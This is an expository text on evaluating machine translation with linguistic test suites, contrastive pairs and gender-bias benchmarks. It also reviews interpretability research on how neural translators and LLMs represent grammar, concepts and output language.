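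A third hypothesis is that the translator always picks the more common meaning of a word. If the common meaning is right in nearly every test sentence, this hypothesis also predicts success at 0.95. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds between it and H₁ by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so no number of correct answers can help decide between them. The method compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so a ratio of 600 to 1 over a weak hypothesis doesn't rule out a better one that nobody listed.

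Choosing the right sentences matters more than having many of them. On sentences that a parser would get right 95% of the time and the last-word program 5% of the time, each correct translation favours the parser by 19 to 1, and two favour it by 361 to 1. Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that, under each hypothesis, one result doesn't affect the chance of the next. Ten sentences that differ only in the name of the subject therefore provide closer to one sentence's worth of evidence than ten.

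### Seven systems on one test suite

A test suite is a set of sentences, each chosen to check one linguistic phenomenon. Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues (2017), in *A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule-Based, Phrase-Based, and Neural MT Engines*, gave the same suite to systems of all three kinds. Google's phrase-based system translated one of their sample sentences, the one about the woman and the book, as "I have the woman of the Book".

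They tested Google Translate twice, in February 2016, when it was phrase-based, and in November 2016, after it became neural. The other systems translating from German were Lucy (a commercial rule-based program), an open-source phrase-based system, and neural systems from the University of Edinburgh, RWTH Aachen University and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). A translation passed if it got the tested phenomenon right, even if it contained other errors. For example, several systems used "make" instead of "take" for a tourist's photos, but passed because the item tested how English forms questions. A linguist judged every output that differed from a corrected version of the old Google translation.

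These are the results from German to English for the three systems of most interest:

| Category | Sentences | Google phrase-based | Google neural | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 17 | 12% | 35% | 42% |
| Composition, including phrasal verbs | 11 | 27% | 73% | 55% |
| Function words | 19 | 5% | 68% | 21% |
| Long-distance dependencies and questions | 66 | 12% | 79% | 62% |
| Multi-word expressions | 42 | 14% | 36% | 7% |
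| Names and terminology | 25 | 48% | 48% | 40% |
| Subordinate clauses | 36 | 22% | 58% | 50% |
| Verb tense, aspect and mood | 529 | 59% | 80% | 91% |
| Verb valency | 32 | 16% | 50% | 44% |
| All | 777 | 46% | 73% | 75% |

RWTH's network scored 63%, Edinburgh's 56%, DFKI's 47% and the open-source phrase-based system 43%.

The rule-based system came first only because of its score on verb forms. Burchardt and colleagues write that verb forms make up about a third of the suite, but their table has 529 of them among 777 sentences, which is 68%. The rule-based system got about 481 of those right and Google's network about 423. Subtracting these from their totals of 583 and 567 leaves 102 correct answers for the rule-based system and 144 for the network on the other 248 sentences, or about 41% against 58%. (The percentages in the table are rounded, so these could be off by a point.) From English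 to German, the rule-based system also led overall, by 83% to 76% over 820 sentences, but 600 of those tested verb forms, and the network was ahead on the remaining 220 by about 59% to 47%.

Burchardt and colleagues warn that their selection does not reflect how often the phenomena occur in real text, and that they were not looking for an overall winner. The scores for each phenomenon are therefore more useful than the total. Verb forms suit a rule-based system because a grammarian can write out the whole conjugation in advance. The rule-based system Lucy correctly translated *Ich hätte nicht lesen gedurft* as "I would not have been allowed to read", while Google's neural system produced "I should not have read", which loses the sense of permission.

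Phrase tables are well suited to idioms. The German idiom *in den sauren Apfel beißen* literally means "to bite into the sour apple" and corresponds to "bite the bullet" in English. Both phrase-based systems produced "bite the bullet", while the rule-based system and all four networks had the workers biting an apple. RWTH's network made it a "clean apple", probably because it confused *sauren* ("sour") with *sauberen* ("clean"). Such a mistake can be better evidence about mechanism than a correct answer. A program that looks up whole words in a dictionary has no obvious way to confuse two words with similar spellings, but a network that builds words from pieces, as RWTH's did, easily might.

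### Do similar results mean similar rules?

Burchardt and colleagues had the impression that neural systems were acquiring some of the rule-based system's abilities. This might suggest, they wrote, that neural translation "indeed learns something like the rules of the language", though they added that the idea needed more investigation. They also calculated how closely the systems' results correlated from English to German:

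| Systems | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Google neural and rule-based | 0.55 |
| Google neural and Edinburgh neural | 0.33 |
| Google neural and DFKI neural | 0.29 |
| Edinburgh neural and DFKI neural | 0.55 |
| Edinburgh neural and rule-based | 0.43 |
| DFKI neural and rule-based | 0.36 |

It is tempting to read the first line as a sign that Google's network had found the grammarians' rules. But two systems can succeed and fail together merely because some sentences are easier than others. Suppose that half the sentences are easy and each system translates 90% of them correctly, that the other half are hard and each translates 20% of those correctly, and that within each half the systems' mistakes are unrelated. Each system is right 55% of the time, and both are right on (0.9² + 0.2²) / 2 = 42.5% of the sentences. The correlation is then

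(0.425 − 0.55²) / (0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.49

without any similarity in how the systems work. Burchardt and colleagues themselves suggest that the 0.55 may come from these two systems' having the most correct answers, and they put little weight on correlations from such small and unbalanced samples.

The other lines also cast doubt on inferring similar mechanisms from correlated results. Google, Edinburgh and DFKI all used encoder-decoder networks with attention, but by that inference Google's network would resemble a hand-written grammar more than it resembled the other two networks. This is possible, since networks with the same design can learn different algorithms, but a difference in quality explains the figures more simply.

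Google's phrase-based system, which pieced together short stretches of text, correctly translated only 12% of the long-distance items and questions, while its neural successor correctly translated 79%. So the network was somehow connecting distant words. It is harder to say whether it used anything like a rule, because a large collection of learned patterns, each covering common verbs in common settings, would also produce many correct verb forms. The two explanations predict different results for rare verbs. A network with a general rule for the German perfect should apply it to *schnitzen* ("to carve") nearly as reliably as to *geben*, while a network with a collection of patterns should do worse as verbs get rarer. The published results don't compare rare verbs with common ones. Many of the verb items also came from conjugation tables, so 529 of them amount to far fewer than 529 independent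 tests.

### Challenge sets and contrastive pairs

*A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) presents 108 short English sentences, each built around one difference between English and French. People who knew both languages answered a yes-or-no question about each translation, which covered only that difference. One sentence was "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us." The French verb has to be plural to agree with "calls", although the singular "mother" is right beside it.

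Two phrase-based systems got 31% and 32% of the sentences right, the researchers' own neural system 53%, and Google's neural system 68%. The better phrase-based system and the researchers' neural system had nearly equal BLEU scores on a standard news test, 36.5 and 36.9, but were 21 percentage points apart on these sentences, which were chosen to expose the difference. The gap was wider on agreement and other matters of word form, where the phrase-based system got 16% right and the neural system 72%.

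The sentence about the mother's calls rules out a shortcut that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. It does not rule out one that uses the first noun in the sentence, because the first noun is "calls". A second sentence takes care of that one:

| Sentence | Correct verb | Nearest-noun shortcut | First-noun shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calls from his mother should have alerted us. | plural | singular | plural |
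| Despite the calls, his mother should have waited. | singular | singular | plural |

Testing either sentence alone leaves one shortcut possible. A system that translates both correctly, and many more like them, is probably using something closer to the grammatical subject, though a more elaborate shortcut might still explain the results.

Human checking limits the size of such tests. Sennrich (2017) found a way round it in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* He took existing English–German translations and had a program insert a single error into a copy of each, which gave about 97,000 contrastive pairs. The errors included a wrong article, a verb that disagrees with its subject, a missing or added negation, and a wrong prefix on a separated verb, as if someone had written *er hörte an* for *er hörte auf*. The network doesn't translate anything. It assigns a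 probability to each version, and passes if

p(correct translation | source) > p(altered translation | source)

A network with no information about the point being tested would pass about half the time. Because each pair differs in one known respect, Sennrich could also measure how accuracy changed with the distance between a subject and its verb. He found that networks that write one character at a time were better at spelling unfamiliar names than networks that write words in pieces, but worse at agreement and at verbs with separated prefixes. That fits the difference in design, since a network writing single characters has to carry information about the subject across many more steps to reach the verb.

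Passing a contrastive test shows only that the network assigns a higher probability to the better of two sentences, and it might never have produced either. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) found that such tests can give false positives, and advised using text that resembles what the model produces. The tests also require the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

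Idioms allow a similar comparison without probabilities. The phrase-based systems that wrote "bite the bullet" may simply have stored the German phrase with that translation, in which case they would also write it about a child who bites into a sour apple. Ármannsson, Hafsteinsson and colleagues (2024), in *Killing Two Flies with One Stone*, tested translation from English into Icelandic with common idioms and with the same phrases in literal contexts. Three simple mechanisms predict three different patterns:

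| Mechanism | Idiomatic context | Literal context |
|---|---|---|
| Translates word by word | wrong | right |
| Always uses a stored idiom | right | wrong |
| Uses the context to decide | right | right |

A test that used only idioms could not separate the second mechanism from the third, because a system with a large phrase table would appear to understand the text.

### Right answers from stereotypes

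Pronouns are useful for testing because the right choice often depends on a word some distance away. In another of Burchardt and colleagues' sample entries, *Lisa hat Lasagne gemacht, sie ist schon im Ofen*, the pronoun *sie* can mean "she" or "it". Here *sie* refers to the lasagne, but the old Google system translated it as "she". In translation from English to German, "it" becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* depending on the gender of the German noun it stands for. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) presents 12,000 contrastive tests of this choice, with equal numbers of the three pronouns. *Es* is the usual translation, so a system that always wrote *es* could look competent on ordinary text, but it would get only one in three of these tests right.

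*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test of whether translation systems use gender stereotypes as a shortcut. It contains 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure." "Her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should have *la doctora*, but Google Translate made the doctor male and the nurse female. If the sentence had "him" instead of "her", a male doctor would be correct, but the translation wouldn't show whether the system had connected the pronoun with the doctor or had just assumed that doctors are men.

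WinoMT therefore includes both kinds of sentence, those in which the person's gender fits the stereotype of the job and those in which it does not. A system that relied only on the pronoun would do equally well on the two groups. One that relied only on the stereotype would get nearly all of the second group wrong. Google's accuracy in three of the eight target languages was:

| Target language | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it |
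|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76% | 38% |
| French | 80% | 54% |
| German | 69% | 57% |

The gap appeared in all eight languages, so stereotypes influenced the output. But the second column is well above zero, so the pronoun or some other cue also had an effect. The results fit a mixture of the two simple hypotheses, but not either one alone.

Stanovsky and colleagues then added "pretty" to descriptions of women and "handsome" to descriptions of men, so the example would begin "The pretty doctor". A reader who already knows whom "her" refers to learns nothing about gender from the adjective. Yet Google's accuracy rose from 53% to 63% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. A system that relies on which words usually appear together would respond this way.

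Some later systems seem to make better use of context. In *The GenderQueer Test Suite*, Friðriksdóttir (2024) evaluated 17 systems on English-to-Icelandic translation and found that LLM-based systems and lightweight models differed significantly in how they handled context for gender agreement. The singular "they" was still a widespread problem.

### Invented translations

In 2018, people noticed that Google Translate, set to Maori-to-English, turned the word "dog" typed nineteen times into a warning about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. Nonsense input constrains the output very little, so the decoder can produce any fluent text it learned in training. The religious tone probably came from the Bible, which makes up much of the translated text available for small languages.

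In a more controlled 2017 study, Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based systems on one kind of text at a time and tested them on sentences of another kind, such as *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"). A network trained on the Koran translated it as "Take heed of your own souls", and one trained on medical documents produced the heading of an official work programme. The phrase-based system with the same medical training wrote "Schaue by dich around", leaving the words it lacked in German. Correct translations from the two designs may be identical, but these failures were easy to tell apart because the phrase table had to account for every German word and the network did not.

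Hallucination is fluent output with little or no basis in the source. Lee, Firat and colleagues (2018) showed in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* that adding a single word to the start of an ordinary sentence could cause it. A system that first worked out what a sentence meant and then expressed that meaning should not mistranslate the whole sentence because of one added word, so the result is evidence against the view that those networks worked in these two stages. It does not show that they generally ignored the source, since no system could translate thousands of new sentences correctly without using what they contain.

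Current models rarely fail in this way on the old tests. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that leading LLMs had a hallucination rate of 0% on established datasets but a significant one on HalloMTBench, the benchmark it introduces. LLMs also tend to fail in other ways, such as answering in the wrong language, adding text or not translating at all. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) describe a system that translated "Enjoy your meal" with a verb form that Russians never use in that sense. The system added a note claiming that this was a common colloquial expression. The note was false, so it cannot have been a reliable account of why the system chose those words.

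### The human parity dispute

In March 2018, a Microsoft team announced that its Chinese–English system had reached human parity on news. Hassan, Aue and colleagues defined parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the machine's translations and of human ones. Their bilingual raters scored sentences one at a time.

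Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) replied in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to choose between the machine's version and a human one, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles.

| Question and unit | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
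| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference between human and machine translations of isolated sentences, but they clearly preferred the human translations of complete articles. In one article, the machine gave a service on the Chinese app WeChat different names in different sentences. A judge who sees only one of those sentences can't detect the inconsistency. A system that translates each sentence separately can keep a name consistent only by luck, so judges can distinguish it from a system that uses the surrounding text by reading whole documents, but mostly not by reading single sentences.

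In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) raised another problem. Half of the Chinese test text had itself been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. When they counted only text first written in Chinese, the human translations ranked above the machine translations. Kocmi and colleagues explain in their report on the 2025 competition that the organisers of the WMT conference now use texts originally written in the source language for this reason.

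*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translation systems now surpass the human reference on measures of accuracy. It also finds that systems rank differently depending on the evaluation method, and argues that any single score favours some qualities of a translation over others.

Even undisputed parity, however, is weak evidence about mechanism. If a professional translator and an LLM each translate 95% of a test correctly, each correct sentence from the LLM is equally likely whether it works as a translator does or in some other way that is equally good, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. Parity is evidence about mechanism only to the extent that other mechanisms would have failed to reach it.

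### What recent test suites find

Burchardt and colleagues' suite has grown since 2017, and the scores on it have risen. *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues, 2020) used about 5,500 items covering 107 phenomena to test eleven German–English systems for WMT's 2020 competition. Average accuracy on negation was 97.3%, but most systems got about 20% of idioms right and about 26% of resultatives, such as *Sie trinkt die Tasse leer*, literally "She drinks the cup empty". Avramidis and colleagues cautioned that a very high score may not mean that systems have mastered a phenomenon, because the items were written at the time of the first neural systems and may have become too easy to reveal difficulties.

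The scoring can also be too lenient. In *Observing the Learning Curve of Neural Machine Translation*, Stadler, Macketanz and Avramidis applied a similar suite to small English–German networks at several stages of training. One item, "Beijing is the capital of China", tested whether the network mistook "China" for porcelain. A network early in training passed even though it translated "capital" as *Kapital*, which means financial capital. It would be wrong to conclude from that pass that the network could resolve ambiguous words.

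By 2025 the best systems did well on much harder material. Manakhimova and colleagues tested the ten top-performing English–Russian systems from WMT25 on a suite of 465 items covering 55 phenomena, and judged the output by the standards of a university course for professional translators. The best three systems, Wenyiil, Algharb and Yandex, each scored 93.1%, and the lowest scored 83.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was statistically level with the leaders at 91.8%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were in the middle group at 89.5% each. Yandex was in the top group on this suite although human judges had ranked it eighth of the ten systems on ordinary text, so skill with isolated difficulties is related to general quality but is not the same thing.

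Multi-word expressions were the hardest category, at 80.4% on average, as they had been for most systems in 2017. The easiest was lexical ambiguity, at 97.0%. Eight of the ten systems got all ten ambiguity items right, which is the result used in the calculation about H₁ and H₂. For each of those eight systems, it favours the use of context over random choice by about 600 to 1. Whether it also favours context over always choosing the most common meaning depends on which meanings the ten sentences required. This problem arose in 2017, when the rule-based system came first on ambiguity. Burchardt and colleagues attributed that to the small number of items and to luck, since the meanings their sentences required happened to be the ones in the system's dictionary.

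Manakhimova and colleagues found clearer signs of flexibility in sentences with no literal solution. For "They shuddered home under the hailstorm", a strong system's translation meant roughly that they trudged home under the hail, huddled against the cold. A weaker system's translation had them return home "trembling". In the wider evaluation, 33 of the 42 systems used forms such as *kupil(a)*, "bought", which allow for both genders, when the English left the speaker's gender open but Russian grammar required one. Some models corrected faulty input without comment, as a human translator might. But the same systems still used near-literal renderings when a sentence allowed it, with English word order and too many possessive pronouns, so any account of their mechanism has to explain both behaviours.

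Across the six test suites at WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues report that systems still have trouble with non-standard input, linguistic complexity, specialised terminology, and the choice and agreement of gender in some language pairs. Some of these suites have a practical purpose. Sigurdsson, Magnússon and colleagues, in *Up to Par?*, tested 34 systems on Icelandic sports language and found that it is still difficult for them. Hauksdottir and Steingrimsson, in *Automated Evaluation for Terminology Translation Related to the EEA Agreement*, aimed to help people choose a system for official documents. A missing sports term shows a gap in vocabulary, which could occur in a system with almost any mechanism.

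Harder tests do not necessarily separate mechanisms better. The WMT25 organisers used a model that predicts difficulty from the source text alone, and kept the news, speech and social media documents it rated hardest. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) had an LLM repeatedly query a translation model and write examples that would be hard for that model. They point out that a perfect score reveals very little about a model's weaknesses. But a test that every system fails cannot distinguish them either, and the examples generated for one model were also hard for others. *TACTICS* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. It calls a test set diagnostic if it contains the phenomena on which systems differ, and deliberately selects sentences to cover those phenomena.

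Ordinary translation tests become too easy as systems improve. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes WMT24++, a test set from two years earlier, as mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 material. WMT (2026) gives this problem as a reason for running test suites, since serious errors in otherwise fluent output can stay "hidden in the average". Machine Translate's copy of the 2026 programme lists eight test-suite papers but not their results. Their subjects include Korean word forms, multi-word expressions, English sentence structures that are missing or formed differently in Icelandic, and cases in which an LLM refuses to translate or invents something.

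One of the eight, by Yusuf Öztop, concerns occupational gender bias and "male default" in translation from Turkish into English. Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". In WinoMT, the sentence determines the right answer, and a stereotype can interfere with it. A Turkish sentence that says only that *o* is a doctor does not indicate gender, so if a system keeps writing "he", the choice must come from its training or from how its developers set it up. The test isolates that influence, which a count of correct translations would miss because "he" and "she" are both acceptable in every test sentence.

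## What researchers have found inside neural translators

Besides testing a translator on sentences, researchers who have its weights can record the vectors it computes, or change one and see what happens to the translation. They have done both to find out whether trained translators contain anything like the stages that linguists wrote by hand. Early work examined encoder-decoder networks, and most work since 2024 examines LLMs with open weights.

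### Reading grammar from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's internal activations. To look for grammatical case, a researcher could run a German-to-English translator on several thousand sentences, save the vector h that the encoder computes for each article, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

P(dative | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

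is close to 1 for datives and close to 0 for everything else. The translator's own weights stay fixed. If the probe then labels the articles in new sentences correctly, the vectors contain information about case. The score needs a baseline, because if only 20% of the articles are datives, a probe that always answers "not dative" is right 80% of the time.

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, asked whether an encoder learns the grammar of its source language by learning to translate. Their probe distinguished active from passive sentences with 92.8% accuracy using the vectors of an English-to-French network, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active". With a similar network that had learned only to repeat its English input, accuracy was 82.7%, so learning to translate made the distinction easy to read from the vectors, while learning to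 store the sentence did not. A finer analysis showed that the encoder had learned some kinds of syntax and missed others.

A year later, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, probed for parts of speech and for the grammatical information in word endings. *A Survey of the Usages of Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2018) highlights two of their results. Networks that build words from characters learned word structure better than networks that treat each word as a unit, presumably because they can connect *gegeben* ("given") with *gegessen* ("eaten") by their shared prefix and ending. The output language also affected how much the encoder learned about the input language.

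The output language seems to matter less for syntax. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, trained networks to translate from English into six languages, then used probes to predict which kinds of phrase each English word belonged to. The six encoders had learned similar syntax, but what they learned differed substantially from a parser's explicit probabilistic grammar. The parser was less accurate overall, yet it often did well on sentences the networks got wrong. If the encoders had rediscovered the grammar, the networks and the parser should have made errors on many of the same sentences.

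Probes show that information is present, not that the network uses it. For that, researchers have to remove or change something.

### Removing heads and changing neurons

A transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel, each called a head. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found that the most important heads in a translator's encoder had consistent functions, many of which a linguist could recognise. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some connected words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, and some picked out the rarest word in the sentence.

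Researchers fitted every attention head in an English-to-Russian network with a gate that could shut it off, then continued training with a penalty for each open gate. This removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points. The specialised heads, those with identifiable functions, were the last to be removed. Because the weights kept adjusting during pruning, the remaining ten heads may have taken on functions of the removed ones. The result therefore shows that ten heads are enough for an encoder, but it doesn't show that the other 38 were unused in the original network.

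Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, studied individual neurons, meaning single entries in an activation vector. They trained several networks separately and looked for neurons whose activity closely matched that of a neuron in another network, reasoning that different networks would learn the same important properties. The search required no linguistic labels. Translation quality depended on the neurons it found, and many of them tracked familiar linguistic phenomena.

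Bau and colleagues could also control translations by changing these neurons. For example, they set a neuron that tracked tense to a value typical of the past tense, left the input sentence alone, and checked whether the verb in the translation changed. This worked in up to about two-thirds of attempts for tense but only about a fifth for gender. The successes are much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because they show that later steps respond to the neuron. The frequent failures suggest that the networks also stored this information elsewhere, particularly for gender.

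### Do the layers follow the pipeline's order?

A rule-based pipeline identifies word forms first, then phrases, then who did what to whom. The best-known claim that a neural network works in the same order concerns BERT, which Google trained in 2018 to fill in missing words in text. BERT's design closely resembles the encoder of a transformer translator, though BERT isn't a translator.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for a series of linguistic tasks. For each task they first gave a probe only the lowest layer, then added the layers above it one at a time. If Δₗ is the improvement in the score from adding layer l, the "expected layer" for the task is

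∑ₗ l · Δₗ / ∑ₗ Δₗ

If adding layer 1 raises a probe's score by 20 points, adding layer 2 raises it by another 10, and later layers add nothing, the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or about 1.3. On average, parts of speech came first, followed by parsing, name recognition, semantic roles such as giver and receiver, and finally coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to).

This order held only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the lower layers favoured interpreting "Toronto" as a place. Higher layers changed the interpretation to a sports team after "smoked" had been identified as something done to an opponent. Apertium's modules mostly cannot make such a correction.

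Later work also cast doubt on the average order. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) points out that some tasks require more of the sentence than others. A word's part of speech often depends on its neighbours, while a pronoun may refer to something twenty words away, so coreference could appear late just because of that distance. By varying the distances in the test sentences, the study obtained 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

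In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the original probes and concluded that the separation into layers lacked conclusive support. Their own probe, GridLoc, also accounted for a word's position in the sentence, the stage of training and the random starting point. They agreed that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but found it too complicated to explain by layers alone. The dispute removes much of the evidence for a fixed sequence, but little of the evidence for linguistic categories in BERT.

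### From shared networks to a shared concept space

The old idea of an interlingua returned when Google trained one network on many language pairs. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network that used the same weights for every pair, while a marker at the start of the input specified the output language. The network could translate between languages that were never paired in its training data. For instance, after training on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish, it could translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish.

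Google's researchers plotted the network's vectors and found that sentences with the same meaning lay close together whatever their language, which they took as a sign of "a form of interlingua". The translations suggested that the languages only partly shared a representation. The network scored about 25 BLEU when it translated Portuguese directly into Spanish and about 31 when it went through English. If the representation had been fully language-neutral, the direct route should have done about as well. Training on a small amount of Portuguese–Spanish text raised direct translation to a satisfactory level.

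LLMs raised a different possibility. About 90% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 was in English, so the model might turn French into English internally before producing Chinese. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this with a method called the logit lens. The logit lens takes the matrix U that normally converts a transformer's final vector into next-token probabilities and applies it to the vector h⁽ʲ⁾ from an earlier layer j:

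pⱼ = softmax(U h⁽ʲ⁾)

Decoding an intermediate layer of a language model gives the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. When Llama 2 translated French *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers gave the English word "flower", and only the last few gave the Chinese one. In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave no sensible word. English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese took over in the last ten.

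Wendler and colleagues were cautious about interpreting this as translation through English. In the middle layers, most of each vector pointed in directions that had little to do with any output word, so the logit lens could not show what that part contained. They proposed that these layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the training text was mostly English. On this account, the vector for *fleur* represents the concept of a flower, and the logit lens shows "flower" because it is the nearest word.

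Experiments that vary the training text support this account over the idea that models literally translate through English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained with different proportions of English formed shared representations even when no language dominated. A small set of features in the models' final layers determined the output language, and changing those features changed the language of the answer.

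### Separating the concept from the output language

The logit lens only observes a network's internal states, whereas activation patching changes them by copying a state from one run into another. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching on the smallest Llama 2 model in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They wrote two prompts, each with five worked examples to establish the languages. The first asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They saved the vector at the last position of the first prompt after some layer j, ran the second prompt up to the same layer, replaced its last vector with the saved one, and let the run continue.

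If the copied vector contains nothing specific to the task yet, the model should still answer with the Chinese word for "lemon". If it contains everything, the model should answer with the Italian word for "book". Between these extremes, the model gave an answer that neither prompt had asked for:

| Layer replaced | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
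| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied vector already specified Italian but not yet the book. The model therefore got the language from one prompt and the concept from the other, which would be impossible if it always stored the two inseparably.

The table covers only the position where the model is about to produce output, so it shows when information reaches that position, not when the model first computes it. In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues instead copied vectors at the position of the word to be translated. When they replaced the vectors for "lemon" with those for "book" at an early layer and every layer after it, the model output the Chinese word for "book", so the concept was already available at that earlier position.

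This still left two explanations. The model might represent the concept independently of language, or it might represent "the German word for book" and have a separate procedure for translating it into each other language. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept from prompts in five input languages. If the vector from prompt i is the sum of a shared concept part z_C and a language part zᵢ, the average over k prompts is

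z_C + (z₁ + … + zₖ) / k

Averaging the vectors across languages preserves the concept and blurs the language-specific parts. The averaged vector made the correct Chinese word more likely than a vector from a single language did, while averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain. If the model relied on a specifically German or Russian word, averaging across languages should have made its translations worse. Six other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, gave the same result.

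The averaging experiment shows that the shared part is enough for translation, but it can't rule out language-specific shades of meaning, because averaging would remove them. Dumas and colleagues also tested simple concepts, such as books and lemons, rather than words like *Waldeinsamkeit*, the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods. Few of their nouns require a choice like the one between "woman" and "wife" when translating *Frau*.

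Anthropic found comparable sharing in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model used similar circuits, or sets of connected internal features, when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Willison (2025) highlights this result in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Anthropic's researchers could also replace "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one output language with another by changing the corresponding features, and the model's answer changed to match.

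Models can share grammatical categories across languages in the same way. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. In Llama 3 and Aya, a model designed for many languages, single features responded to categories such as number, gender and tense across unrelated languages. Changing these features altered translations in predictable ways. *The Same but Different* found that models use the same circuit for grammatical processes that English and Chinese share. For processes that only one of the languages has, such as marking the past tense on the verb in English, the models used additional components.

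### Language heads and translation heads

Since 2025, researchers have tried to find out which parts of an LLM do the translating. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 single words to translate, with prompts like "English: cloud – Chinese:". They compared these with prompts in which "Nothing" replaced the name of the output language, and measured how much each component contributed to the difference. Fewer than 5% of the attention heads contributed much. Disabling those heads sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling random ones changed it by no more than two percentage points.

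Some of the important heads attended to the word to be translated, some to the names of the languages and the punctuation that marked the task, and some to neighbouring tokens. Translation directions that shared an input or output language also shared more than 60% of their important heads. The layers between the heads then combined the information the heads had collected. In translations of "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, the combined vectors were closest to English in layers 16 to 26, as in Wendler and colleagues' experiments.

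Single words leave out most of what makes translation hard. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended the method to sentences, using several families of models and 20 directions between English and ten other languages. They divided the task into writing in the right language and preserving the meaning. A clean prompt contained five sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence. To isolate the language, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into assorted other languages. To isolate the meaning, they replaced them with random sentences in the right language. Then they restored one head at a time to its usual state under clean prompts and measured

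Δ = log p(y | damaged prompt, head restored) − log p(y | damaged prompt)

where y is the correct next token. If restoring a head raises the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4.

In Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, only about five of 1,024 heads stood out for each of the two damaged prompts, and they were mostly the same in all 20 translation directions. Lasnier and colleagues call the heads that restored the language "language heads" and those that restored the meaning "translation heads". The two groups were mostly distinct, but they overlapped more than expected by chance. About 12 of the 51 heads in the top 5% of each group were shared, or 13% of the combined set, whereas chance alone would produce only two or three.

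They next added the heads' average output vectors to the model while it processed a sentence with no examples or instructions. With about 1% of the heads of each kind, Gemma translated about as well as when it was told to translate. Neither kind was enough alone. The meaning-preserving vectors from one language pair also worked nearly as well for another, except when one of the languages was Wolof, a West African language that the model handled badly. When Lasnier and colleagues converted a smaller Gemma model's language vectors into words, the vector for French gave "French" and "Quebec", and the one for Swahili gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya".

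Switching off 1% of the language heads made Gemma mix several languages in one sentence when it translated out of English. When it translated into English, it still wrote in English, but switching off the translation heads ruined the content. English seems to be the model's default output language.

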